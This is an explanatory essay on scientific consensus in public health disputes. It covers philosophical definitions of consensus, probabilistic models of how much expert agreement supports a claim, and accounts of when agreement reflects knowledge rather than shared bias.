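# Scientific Consensus and Its Use in Public Health Disputes

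## What is a scientific consensus, and what does "the science says" claim?

A scientific consensus is agreement on a stated proposition by nearly all qualified researchers in the relevant field. Examples include the agreement that HIV causes AIDS and that human activity has warmed the climate. Governments, courts and newspapers appeal to such agreement when they need to answer a question they cannot investigate themselves. A consensus claim is a public assertion that the agreement exists, usually made to support a belief or a policy. In public health, it is often shortened to "the science says". Such claims have been common in the disputes over COVID-19 and in the American vaccine dispute of 2025 and 2026. Philosophers who study how people gain knowledge from one another ask what the agreement consists of and what it proves.

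People have two conflicting intuitions about scientific consensus. One is that the number of scientists who hold a view does not settle whether it is true. In *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology, the novelist Michael Crichton (2003) argued that consensus is the business of politics, whereas science "requires only one investigator who happens to be right" and whose results others can check against the world. One of his examples was pellagra, a disease that was killing large numbers of poor Americans in the 1920s. Most scientists blamed a germ. Joseph Goldberger, a government doctor, produced the disease by diet alone, then injected himself with a patient's blood and swallowed scabs from patients' rashes without falling ill. By Crichton's account, Goldberger's colleagues continued to disagree with him for years.

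The opposite intuition is that most people who stand alone against the experts are wrong. Boaz Miller acknowledges both intuitions in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, noting that the Indiana House of Representatives could not change the value of pi by voting on it in 1897, but that for every Galileo there are hundreds of forgotten contrarians.

Crichton's case is weaker than his examples make it look. *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'*, a reply on the climate website Skeptical Science, objects that he never defines "consensus". He also relies on consensus himself, since few people in his audience can have read Goldberger's experiments, and they believed the story because doctors now agree that Goldberger was right. Crichton adds that nobody invokes a consensus for E=mc², and infers that people do so only where the science is shaky. Another explanation is that nobody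 outside physics is fighting over E=mc². In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Miller lists several marks of a hard case, one of which is that the claim would oblige people to do something they would rather not, such as wear a mask or vaccinate their children. People appeal to agreement when there is a public dispute, which can happen over solid science as well as weak science.

The two intuitions are compatible if agreement is evidence that a proposition is true but doesn't make it true. First-order evidence, such as trials, measurements and observations, bears directly on the question. Higher-order evidence is evidence about what the first-order evidence supports, such as how competent people have judged it. Goldberger's experiments were first-order evidence about the cause of pellagra, while his colleagues' opinion was higher-order evidence that supported the wrong conclusion.

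How much weight higher-order evidence deserves depends on who is assessing the claim. Finnur Dellsén observes in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science* that consulting the consensus is often a layperson's most reliable way to assess a scientific claim, and sometimes the only realistic one. A researcher with direct access to the data is in a different position, and Goldberger was entitled to trust his experiments. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, rejects the idea that people who disagree must keep revising their judgements until they agree, and *No Testimonial Route to Consensus* presents serious problems for any policy of deferring to the majority of one's own group. Nobody can simply add the experts' verdict to the evidence from the trials, because the verdict rests largely on those trials. A speaker who cites both has partly counted the trials twice.

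### Who has to agree, and how many of them

The scope of a consensus depends on whose opinion counts. In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker warns against the obvious and, he says, tempting test of membership in a professional body, because academic institutions have too often given in to threats, money and the shared biases of their members. His extreme example is the German universities under the Nazis. *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Godfrey, 2025) reprints the passage.

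Experts can also have genuine credentials in the wrong field. In May 2020, Israel's National Security Council formed an expert panel on how the country should leave its coronavirus restrictions. Miller notes that most of its members were physicists who had never worked on health. They could all have agreed without producing a scientific consensus about the epidemic, because a consensus has to come from the field that studies the question.

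Scholars also disagree about how much dissent a consensus allows. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* attributes to Tucker, on the basis of a 2003 article, the view that a consensus exists only where no expert dissents. People who think the earth is flat don't prevent a consensus on this view, because they are not experts. Miller finds this too strict, since any large scientific community is likely to contain somebody who disagrees. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet research, treatment and prevention all proceed on the basis that it does, universities teach it as fact, and the deniers struggle to get their views heard. For Miller, a consensus exists when institutions have adopted a view and dissent from it is marginal.

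The gap between them may be narrower than that. In the passage that Godfrey reprints, Tucker explicitly does not require universal agreement. He allows for dissenters as long as they are similar enough for a common bias to explain their dissent, as he thinks fundamentalist religion explains creationism. But this is part of his test for whether an agreement reflects knowledge, not for whether the agreement exists.

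Dellsén calls complete agreement "unanimity" and reserves "consensus" for overwhelming agreement that leaves room for some dissent. He doubts that any one percentage marks the boundary. A split of 51 to 49 is only a majority, while a demand for 100 per cent would rule out the 97 per cent agreement that researchers have reported on human-caused warming. The philosopher Peter Vickers sets a threshold of 95 per cent of a large, international and diverse community for claims that he considers safe from future revision. He wants scientists kept away from the threshold, and Miller warns that people who set out to reach it might do so by coercion or suppression. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a little dissent can even be reassuring, because perfect agreement is also what one would expect if most of the experts had merely copied the others.

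Miller writes that the scientific mainstream both marginalises and suppresses the HIV dissenters. This makes his own criterion awkward, because a community can do the same to people who are right. Dellsén describes an extreme case, in which a theory's supporters are a minority of their field but include everyone with influence over what the field investigates and publishes. He thinks it is in some ways natural to call that a consensus. Doing so in a public dispute would mislead, because someone who hears that "scientists agree" takes this as a claim about how many scientists have judged the evidence that way, rather than about who controls the journals.

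### What they agree on

The social epistemologist Steve Fuller distinguishes accidental from essential consensus. In an accidental consensus, each person arrives at the same belief alone, for private reasons, and perhaps with a different understanding of the question, as when nearly all of a thousand strangers give a pollster the same answer. In an essential consensus, a group settles on a belief through shared standards of evidence and a shared sense of what is relevant. Fuller regards only the essential kind as genuine, and he also wants the members to interpret their theory in the same way. Miller thinks this last requirement is excessive. Physicists disagree profoundly over what quantum mechanics implies about the world, but they all use the same mathematics and apply it to the same phenomena. Miller thinks it is enough for researchers to share their formalism, their working picture of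 what the world contains and their standards of evidence, provided that the consensus is limited to what they share.

The proviso matters a good deal outside physics, because loose wording can create agreement out of nothing. In 1994 a United Nations conference in Cairo adopted a consensus document on population and development. According to a study that Miller cites, it held together because the delegations could each read terms such as "reproductive rights" in their own way. Scientists do this too. The biochemist Peter Mitchell, as *Explicating different ways of consensus making* recounts, published a table of expert opinion to show his field coming round to his chemiosmotic hypothesis. It listed some colleagues as half convinced that he was right. They were in fact convinced that he was half right. (Mitchell later won a Nobel Prize for the theory, which does nothing for the accuracy of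 the table.)

Depth also depends on the attitude behind the agreement. Scientists can accept a theory, treating it as true for the purposes of their work, without believing it. Some eighteenth-century researchers, for example, reasoned with caloric, an invisible fluid of heat, and took no view on whether it was real. Scientists can also agree on how confident to be in a claim. Dellsén defines a credence-consensus as one in which a sufficiently high proportion of the group assign the claim a probability within a reasonably small margin ε of some number c.

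The definition does not require c to be close to 1. Suppose that almost every epidemiologist in a country gives a winter wave of infection a probability between 0.55 and 0.65. Then c is 0.6 and ε is 0.05, so they agree closely that the matter is uncertain. A minister who said the experts agree a wave is coming would misreport them, and so would a critic who said they are divided.

### Agreement inside science and agreement for policy

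Researchers can agree on what causes a disease well before anyone agrees on what doctors should do about it. Miller credits Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel with the terms for these two kinds of agreement. An academic consensus is an agreement among researchers on a question internal to research. An interface consensus answers a question that connects science to policy or practice, and it typically involves officials and laypeople as well as scientists. Academic peers meet as equals, but *Explicating different ways of consensus making* stresses that at the interface one side has to take a good deal on trust from the other.

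The consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health show how the two kinds interact. At each conference, a panel with no financial or career stake in the topic heard the evidence and wrote a statement. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that the 1994 conference on *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, came too late to contribute to the science, because researchers had already agreed that antibiotics work against peptic ulcers. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* answers that the panel also had to decide other questions, including which infected people doctors should treat. Agreement that antibiotics work did not settle that question. The panel recommended treating every infected ulcer patient, whether in a first attack or a relapse, and judged the data insufficient to justify treating infected people who had no ulcer.

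Interface consensus can also differ between countries. An American conference on breast cancer screening in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 came to different conclusions, and the Danes declined to recommend general mammography even for women over 50. Solomon attributes this to differences in countries' resources and values. She notes that Britain did not routinely screen elderly women because it was not cost-effective, a consideration that counts for less in the United States. Her explanation is plausible, but the conferences were six years apart, and new evidence may account for some of the difference.

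A meta-consensus is agreement that the process for reaching a decision was adequate. For example, a member of an appointments committee may still prefer the losing candidate but accept that the committee listened properly and that its choice should stand. John Beatty and Alfred Moore recommend that scientific communities aim for this kind of agreement and leave room for open dissent on the substance. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* doubts that determined minorities will accept decisions so readily. According to Van Bouwel and Van Oudheusden, a meta-consensus covers who may take part, which issues are open and when discussion stops, and minorities can contest any of these. A critic who objects to the membership of a vaccine committee is disputing the meta-consensus, so pointing to the size of the committee's majority does not answer the objection.

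### "The science says close the schools"

"The science says" is also vague because it can combine a fact, the size of an effect, a forecast and a recommendation, each of which requires different experts and evidence. Suppose a minister in the spring of 2020 says "the science says close the schools". That statement includes at least the following claims:

| Part | What the minister is asserting | Who is competent to judge | What evidence it needs |
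|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Children catch the virus at school and pass it on | Virologists, infectious-disease doctors, field epidemiologists | Tests for infection, antibody surveys, contact tracing in schools and homes |
| Size of effect | Closing schools cuts transmission by a substantial amount | Epidemiologists and statisticians who specialise in cause and effect | Comparisons of places and periods with schools open and closed |
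| Forecast | If schools stay open, local hospitals will run out of beds within weeks | Modellers with knowledge of the local population and its hospitals | Models that use local data, and a record of how earlier forecasts turned out |
| Recommendation | The government should close the schools | No single profession | All of the above, the costs to children and parents, and a judgement about whose losses matter most |

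Agreement on one claim does not imply agreement on a related one. Virologists might all agree that children transmit the virus while nobody knows how much closing schools would achieve. The effect of closing schools is hard to isolate because many governments did it in the same weeks that they banned gatherings and told adults to stay at home.

A forecast can also fail because sound general knowledge does not fit local conditions. In 1986 radioactive fallout contaminated grazing land in Cumbria, in the north of England, and scientists confidently predicted that caesium levels in the vegetation and the lambs would soon fall. They were repeatedly wrong. Miller explains that their model was based on observations of alkaline clay soils, which lock caesium in, whereas the soil in Cumbria was acid peat, in which caesium stayed mobile and kept returning to the plants. A model of school transmission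 based on one country's class sizes and households could fail in another country for a similar reason.

The recommendation involves people whom the other rows leave out. Education researchers can estimate what pupils lose in a term at home, and economists can estimate how much their parents lose in wages. But neither they nor epidemiologists have the professional standing to say how many weeks of schooling are worth one hospital admission, so an epidemiologist who answers that question does so as a citizen, even if the epidemiology is sound.

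The same division applies to the minister's critics. Showing that the forecast was far too high does not show that children do not spread the virus. A scientist who opposes the closures may accept everything in the table except its last row. Officials and admirers would then be wrong to call that scientist a dissenter from the science.

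## How strongly does agreement among experts support a claim?

Agreement among experts on a factual claim is higher-order evidence for it, and probability theory offers a way to measure the strength of that evidence. The oldest result is a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, and that chance must be greater than one half. The voters must also be independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, larger groups are more likely to produce a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

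If 101 independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls more than ten below that average. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

Condorcet's calculation gives the probability of a correct majority before anyone has voted. A layperson who already knows how the experts voted can use Bayes's theorem to work out how probable the claim is. The layperson starts with some odds on the claim and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the experts' verdict is if the claim is true than if it is false. An expert who is right 60 per cent of the time endorses a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.4,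 so one endorsement has a ratio of 1.5. The ratios of independent endorsements multiply, so ten from such experts have a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability of a claim from 50 to 98 per cent.

If nine of the ten experts had copied the first, they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio would stay at 1.5 and the probability at 60 per cent. Somebody who saw only a list of ten names could not tell whether the experts had copied or reached their conclusions independently.

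The starting odds matter too. If a claim had a 1 per cent chance of being true before the experts spoke, ten independent endorsements would raise it to only about 37 per cent.

Each expert who accepts the claim multiplies its odds by 1.5, and each who rejects it divides them by 1.5, so only the margin counts. A split of 55 to 45 among a hundred experts therefore carries the same weight as agreement among all ten experts in a group of ten. This looks wrong because the calculation treats the experts' reliability as known, when in practice a close split suggests that they are not much better than chance on that question.

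### Experts who make the same mistakes

Experts are seldom independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other's votes but does not ensure their independence, since they may still have read the same reports and learned the same methods. If the leading trial of a drug is misleading, it will mislead cardiologists who have never met. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated" and blame the assumption that it holds for the false conclusion that very large crowds are infallible.

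Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of experts, meaning the number of independent experts whose average judgement would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between any two of their judgements, with the truth held fixed. The formula holds because independent errors partly cancel in an average, while shared errors do not. At r = 0.1, a hundred experts count as about nine independent ones, and a thousand count as fewer than ten. At r = 0.3, a hundred count as about three. Adding more experts to a large group hardly helps because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

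The truth has to be held fixed because competent people agree simply by being right. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, so that much agreement is no sign of copying. The formula is exact only for averages of numerical estimates. It is a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts, because experts who all follow one opinion leader can behave differently from experts who influence each other in pairs, even when r is the same.

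Some theorists have tried to rescue Condorcet's theorem by treating everything the experts share as given, so that their remaining errors may be independent. But the theorem also requires each expert to be more likely right than wrong. When the shared evidence is misleading, each expert is more likely to be wrong, and adding experts makes the majority more likely to be wrong too.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore proved a theorem with a weaker condition, that shared circumstances which help experts by a given amount are at least as likely as those which mislead them by the same amount. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. The limit is the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. Suppose it points the right way on 85 per cent of questions, neither way on 10 per cent and the wrong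 way on 5 per cent. Accuracy would then level off at 90 per cent. Adding experts can correct individual mistakes in reading the trials but not flaws in the trials themselves.

### Unanimity that is too good to be true

Adding more experts who agree can weaken the case for a claim if a fault might make them all agree regardless of the truth. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates this effect for several kinds of evidence, including police line-ups. Its error rates come from research in which people watched a staged crime. Witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48 per cent of the time, and the researchers estimated that they would pick an innocent suspect about 13 per cent of the time.

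Suppose that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

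The same arithmetic applies to experts. Suppose that each is right 90 per cent of the time, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault that makes all of them endorse the claim whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio for n unanimous experts is

(0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01)

| Unanimous experts | Ratio with no shared fault | Ratio with a 1% chance of a shared fault | Probability of the claim, from even odds |
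|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 67 | 98.5% |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 36 | 97% |
| 30 | about 4 × 10²⁸ | 5 | 84% |

If thirty experts work independently and each is right 90 per cent of the time, all thirty will be right only about 4 per cent of the time. When all thirty do agree, an error they share is therefore a serious rival explanation. The possibility of a shared error also limits how strongly agreement can support a claim. If such an error would lead every expert to endorse a false claim at least 1 per cent of the time, unanimous support can be at most 100 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, however many experts there are and however good they are.

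Gunn and colleagues cite Jewish law as an ancient precedent for distrusting unanimity. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. In their line-up model, guilt would be scarcely more likely than innocence if 23 witnesses all identified the same suspect. However, the Talmudic passage they quote gives a different reason for the acquittal. Sentence had to wait until the next day in the hope of new points for the defence.

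The paradox arises only under two conditions. First, a fault in the method must leave the experts' answers unrelated to the truth. Gunn and colleagues show that if the faulty method is still slightly better than chance at telling true from false, confidence falls for a while and then climbs back towards certainty as the results accumulate. Second, the experts must be fallible enough for unanimity to be surprising. Thirty people who are each right 99.9 per cent of the time would all be right in 97 cases out of 100, so astronomers' unanimous agreement that the earth is round is no reason for suspicion.

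### Dissent that strengthens the case

Dellsén uses a mathematical model to support his argument that a few dissenters can be reassuring. In his example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of the 100 experts in a field accept a theory. The layperson allows a 1 per cent chance of groupthink, in which virtually all the others adopt the majority view without looking at the evidence. Otherwise, each of the remaining 49 judges the theory independently, accepting it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Support for the theory is then strongest when 95 experts accept it, which is roughly the first 51 plus nine-tenths of the other 49. Complete agreement gives noticeably less support, about as much as 86 acceptances, because groupthink would be very likely to produce it.

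The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.9. If each expert were right 99 per cent of the time, all 49 would accept a true theory in about 61 per cent of cases, and unanimity would not be surprising. Dellsén therefore limits the argument to theories about which there is some reason to think scientists could be wrong, which excludes the theory that bacteria cause tuberculosis.

He also assumes that experts who think for themselves would almost never agree on a false theory. This is harder to accept, because misleading evidence could lead 95 experts to accept a false theory and five to dissent without any groupthink. A few dissenters are evidence against mass copying, but not against the other 95 having made the same honest mistake.

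Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that experts' disagreement on neighbouring questions can support the consensus they do share. Climate sceptics have drawn the opposite conclusion, citing scientists' arguments over an alleged pause in warming as a reason to distrust them on human-caused warming generally. Dellsén reasons that a field that agrees on a badly supported theory probably agrees too easily, and so would tend to agree on other things as well. Open disagreement within a field is therefore a sign that its members are hard to convince.

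Disagreement on other theories supports the consensus if and only if it is more probable when the evidence justifies the consensus than when it does not. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a layperson who was 75 per cent confident that the consensus was justified should become about 86 per cent confident. Dellsén acknowledges that probability theory does not require anyone to accept such numbers. A sceptic who thinks the disagreement reveals poor methods will reverse the two probabilities and conclude that it counts against the consensus.

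Dellsén's reasoning counts against hiding disagreement. In 1956 a panel of American geneticists issued an agreed report on the dangers of radiation. According to John Beatty's history of the panel, which Dellsén cites, its members appear to have withheld their disagreements on related questions for fear of losing authority. If Dellsén is right, disclosing those disagreements should have made the public trust them more.

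### Does trusting a colleague add evidence?

Scientists hold many of their beliefs because they trust the colleagues who did the research. Philosophers disagree about whether such beliefs add any support for a claim. Barnett gives the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally able neighbours. Beth and Chad have one answer and Anna has another, but the student saw Chad copy from Beth. Most philosophers would say that Chad's answer adds no support beyond Beth's.

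Jennifer Lackey challenged this view in 2013. As Barnett recounts, she distinguishes blind copying from reliance in which a person assesses the source and watches for reasons to doubt it. If Chad checked Beth's working, or satisfied himself that she was good at logic before copying, his agreement adds some support. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, illustrates her point with two experts who separately form the same belief from the same new book. Each has used professional knowledge to judge the book, so a novice who hears both has more reason to accept the belief than a novice who hears only one. In *When experts disagree*, Coady also rejects the general principle that opinions add nothing unless they are independent. He argues that Alvin Goldman's defence of it relied on an illegitimate assumption in the formal proof and on unconvincing examples.

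Barnett defends a version of the principle by changing what counts as dependence. In Barnett's sense, one opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew how both people formed their opinions could have predicted the first from the second with certainty, even if the two people had never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who determine the sex of chickens by the same method, which is 90 per cent reliable and which nobody ever misapplies. Their shared verdict on a given chicken is no stronger evidence than one person's verdict. Laboratories that all use the same faulty test are in a similar position.

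This definition fits Lackey's cases. Suppose that Beth is right five times in six, and that Chad copies her answer unless he catches a mistake, which he does for half of her mistakes. On a question with two possible answers that start out equally likely, Beth's answer alone has an 83 per cent chance of being right. If Chad agrees after checking it, the chance rises to 91 per cent. If he had worked independently and been as accurate as Beth, his agreement would have raised it to 96 per cent.

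An expert's endorsement supports a claim to the extent that the expert would probably have objected if the claim were false. A referee who reran the analysis adds much more support than a committee member who trusted the chair's reputation, but readers can't tell the two apart from their signatures.

### How a community comes to agree

The calculations above treat the experts' opinions as fixed. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's 1981 model describes how a group might move from disagreement to consensus. Each member assigns the claim a probability and gives every member, including themselves, a weight that reflects how far they trust that person on the question. Each person's weights add up to one. Everyone then replaces their probability with the average of the group's probabilities, weighted by their trust in each member, and repeats this until the probabilities converge.

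Suppose that Ruth starts at 0.8 and gives three-quarters of the weight to her own opinion, while Omar starts at 0.4 and gives equal weight to both. After one round they are at 0.7 and 0.6, after two they are at 0.675 and 0.65, and eventually they meet at two-thirds. Neither has learned anything new about the claim, and Ruth's starting opinion has counted for twice as much as Omar's solely because of how much they trust each other.

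In one model of consensus, members whose trust links them closely enough always converge, even on something false. Miller reports that he and Tucker consider the model too idealised to bear on real consensuses. Gasparri, a critic, replies that it gives an account of how trust and belief develop within a community, which their own theories lack. That reply is fair, but a description of how people converge is not evidence that they converge on the truth.

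Averaging can also waste information. If ten independent experts each reach a probability of 60 per cent from private evidence, the average is 60 per cent, but the Bayesian calculation gives 98 per cent. Averaging makes more sense when people have seen the same data and read it differently. Martini and Sprenger mention conservation biologists who disagree about the size of an endangered population, and they examine the cases for weighting everyone equally and for giving better judges more weight. The choice can matter a great deal. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time takes a majority vote with two independent colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time.

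In papers published in 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. The scientists use whichever method currently looks better to them, see some of their colleagues' results and update their beliefs by Bayes's theorem. Communities in which everyone sees everyone's results settle on a method sooner, but they settle on the worse one more often than communities in which each scientist sees the results of only a few others.

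Unlucky early results can lead experts to agree on a mistaken view. A new treatment that works for 60 per cent of patients will help four or fewer of the first ten about one time in six. If every doctor hears of such a run at once, they may all return to the old treatment, and then nobody collects the results that would expose the mistake. In a less connected community, someone who has not heard the bad news continues testing. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, which most researchers set aside after a large study in 1954 failed to find any bacteria.

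Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reported in 2017 that the effect Zollman found appears only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small samples and little difference between the methods. Zollman's result is therefore a reason for caution about a consensus that formed quickly around a few early studies, but not a general argument for keeping scientists apart.

### What the models leave out

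All these calculations need numbers that nobody has. Miller notes that it is unclear when Condorcet's conditions hold in practice, or how anyone could tell. To measure how correlated experts' errors are, one must know which of their judgements were wrong, which requires already knowing the right answers. Experts' records on questions that have since been settled can help, though less so with a new virus.

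Most of the models also treat experts as instruments that give readings, whereas scientists exchange reasons. When scientists pool their evidence, their judgements become more alike, but each judgement rests on more information. The higher correlation lowers the effective number of experts, and the formula for that number does not include the gain in accuracy. The models also usually leave out who was able to join the field and how the evidence reached the scientists. A company, for example, may have passed on only the studies that suited it. Observers often have to rely on indirect signs of independence, such as the social diversity of the people who agree.

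Finally, jury theorems apply only to questions with a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Whether closing schools slows an epidemic is such a question. Philosophers disagree about whether every question of what a government ought to do has such an answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the questions in political votes are often ambiguous. A panel could vote unanimously to close schools while its members answered different parts of the question.

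## When does agreement show knowledge, and when only shared belief?

Since nobody can directly measure how far experts' errors are correlated, several philosophers ask what caused the experts to agree. They may agree because they know the claim is true, because they share a bias or fear for their careers, or by luck. An agreement is a knowledge-based consensus if knowledge explains it better than the other causes do.

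Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. In Miller's example, someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen, finds chewed cheese and spots a hole under the cupboard can conclude that there is a mouse without having seen it. The conclusion depends on background knowledge and could be wrong, for instance if a child's hamster has escaped. Similarly, a layperson who cannot judge the evidence for a claim may still be able to find out who paid for the research and whether dissenters lost their jobs.

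If a bias better explains the experts' agreement, their claim may still be true, and they may have excellent evidence for it. Miller stresses that the bias shows only that their agreement gives an outsider no additional reason to believe the claim.

### Can unrelated biases produce the same belief?

In a 2003 article that Miller discusses at length, Tucker set out three conditions for attributing a consensus to knowledge. The members must agree without coercion, unlike Soviet biologists, who risked the Gulag if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation. The group must be "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that no part of it shares an interest, ideology or bias that could explain the agreement. It must also be large, because a few dissimilar people can easily agree by chance. Tucker compares the demand for heterogeneity to a controlled experiment. If the patients who recover have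 nothing in common except the drug they took, the drug probably cured them.

Solomon had already argued in *Social Empiricism* (2001) that a varied group can agree by accident, when unrelated influences push its members in the same direction. Miller sides with her and gives the history of peptic ulcers as an example. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. The scientist whose 1954 study had found no bacteria was far more eminent than the supporters of the bacterial theory. Physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies were selling patented antacids that patients had to keep taking, whereas a single course of antibiotics would have cured them. These influences were largely unrelated, but they all favoured the acid theory.

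Tucker replies that such coincidences are improbable because the probabilities multiply. Suppose a community consists of five groups with different biases, and each bias has an even chance of leading its group to accept a claim. All five groups will then accept it only about 3 per cent of the time. But if each chance were 90 per cent, all five would accept it 59 per cent of the time.

Miller thinks biases often favour the same view, since people with many interests are bound to share some. He notes elsewhere that the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic doctrines but all reject homosexuality, and that their agreement is no evidence that they are right. He also objects that Tucker calculates the probability of complete agreement, which is low in a large group whatever causes it. If each of a hundred people has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, all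 will accept it less than 1 per cent of the time, but at least ninety will accept it about 99 per cent of the time. Tucker has since conceded that his argument covers only complete agreement.

The ulcer case is a little less damaging to Tucker than it looks. Scientists who believed that bacteria could not survive in stomach acid were reasoning in an ordinary way from a mistaken premise, rather than showing bias. But the objection does affect how an outsider should use his test. The experts need to have competing interests as well as differing from one another in other ways. If a drug's manufacturer, the insurers who would rather not pay for it and the makers of a rival treatment all accept that it works, bias is a poor explanation of their agreement.

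### Agreement without knowledge

Miller describes three kinds of consensus that are not based on knowledge. In one of them, non-cognitive consensus, people agree for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. His example is the 1956 radiation panel, whose members feared losing authority to physicists and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

A lucky consensus is correct but could easily have been wrong. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment has a true belief about the time but does not know what time it is. A community is in a similar position if it accepts a true theory only because nobody happened to think of an attractive alternative.

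Miller uses the term epistemic misfortune for cases where something systematically misleads people and they have little chance of noticing. The cause can be misleading evidence or a prejudice that everyone around them shares. A bias that careful reflection would correct does not count. Darwin, for example, accepted the belief of his time that "savages" were mentally inferior to Europeans, and Miller doubts that an upper-class Victorian could have recognized the error. Darwin also thought women inferior to men, but Miller does not excuse this as misfortune, because Darwin knew women who were as able as the men around him.

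Miller proposes three conditions that together make these explanations unlikely. The first, social calibration, means that the people who agree share a formalism and standards of evidence, which makes their agreement genuine. The second, apparent consilience, means that different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. For example, a pattern that shows up under several types of microscope is unlikely to be an artefact of one of them. The third, social diversity, means that the people who agree differ in sex, politics, employer, funding and other respects that could affect their judgement. A consensus can meet each condition to varying degrees.

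Miller asks only for apparent consilience because researchers have no agreed method for combining different kinds of evidence. Even with medicine's familiar ranking, which puts randomised trials above observational studies, different people can reach different conclusions from the same studies.

He defends the need for social diversity with an imaginary case. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Epidemiologists find no significant link, and chemists find that cigarette smoke becomes less carcinogenic in the open air. An outsider then discovers that tobacco companies funded all of these studies, directly or indirectly. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

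One could object that the evidence only looked consilient, so the example does not show that diversity matters in its own right. Miller replies in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* that somebody still had to notice the lack of diversity to discover the problem. This is a good reply for outsiders, who can usually find out who funded a study more easily than they can check its chemistry.

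The example nevertheless supports only a requirement for diverse funding, which is narrower than the one Miller draws from it. A consensus among men and women from forty countries would not be trustworthy if they all lived on tobacco grants. Miller also wants general diversity, as a protection against biases nobody has thought of, and compares it to randomisation, which tends to balance both known and unknown differences between patients. The analogy is imperfect because nobody recruits scientists at random, and a community can be diverse in every visible respect and still share an unnoticed bias.

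Miller does have evidence that unnoticed biases occur. Biologists used to describe fertilisation as the work of an active sperm and a passive egg, and many claimed that the sperm's tail drove it into the egg. He cites research suggesting that the tail is too weak to do this and that structures on the outside of the egg bring the sperm in. He blames stereotypes about men and women for the error.

### Judging the theory or judging the debate

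Other accounts rely on fewer kinds of information. In 2007 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argued that the consensus on human-caused climate change deserved trust because the theory had five marks of good science: observations supported it, its predictions had succeeded, attempts to falsify it had failed, different kinds of evidence converged on it, and it explained what scientists had observed.

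Miller objects that Oreskes's test makes the consensus unnecessary. If only a minority of scientists accepted a theory with the five marks, and the majority preferred one without them, the test would still favour the minority's theory. That may well be the right verdict, but a layperson who could check the five marks would not need to ask what most scientists think.

The philosopher Helen Longino looks instead at how a community conducts its debates. According to Miller, she regards an agreement as collective knowledge if the community follows four norms:

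- It has public venues for criticism.
- Its members respond to criticism and change their views where necessary.
- It has publicly recognised standards for evaluating theories.
- Only intellectual ability and relevant expertise determine who has a say.

Longino argues that researchers always rely on background assumptions when they interpret data, and that critics with different assumptions can expose the biased ones. Her norms suit a layperson, who can observe how scientists treat their critics without understanding the science. Alvin Goldman argues that the norms are either too loose or too strict. Creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals would meet them on a generous reading, while evolutionary biologists would fail a demanding one because they don't engage with creationists. Solomon and Richardson add that scientists have gained knowledge without following the norms, and that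 communities which do follow them can keep bad theories for a long time, because members who are free to criticise a theory may not do so.

Longino answers that creationists, witch-hunters and readers of tea leaves would all fail a proper application of the norms. Miller thinks these examples miss the difficulty. Suppose two communities follow the norms equally well, but someone in only one of them thinks of a better theory. The other community will keep accepting the worse one. Longino would have to say that both communities have knowledge, even though their theories contradict each other.

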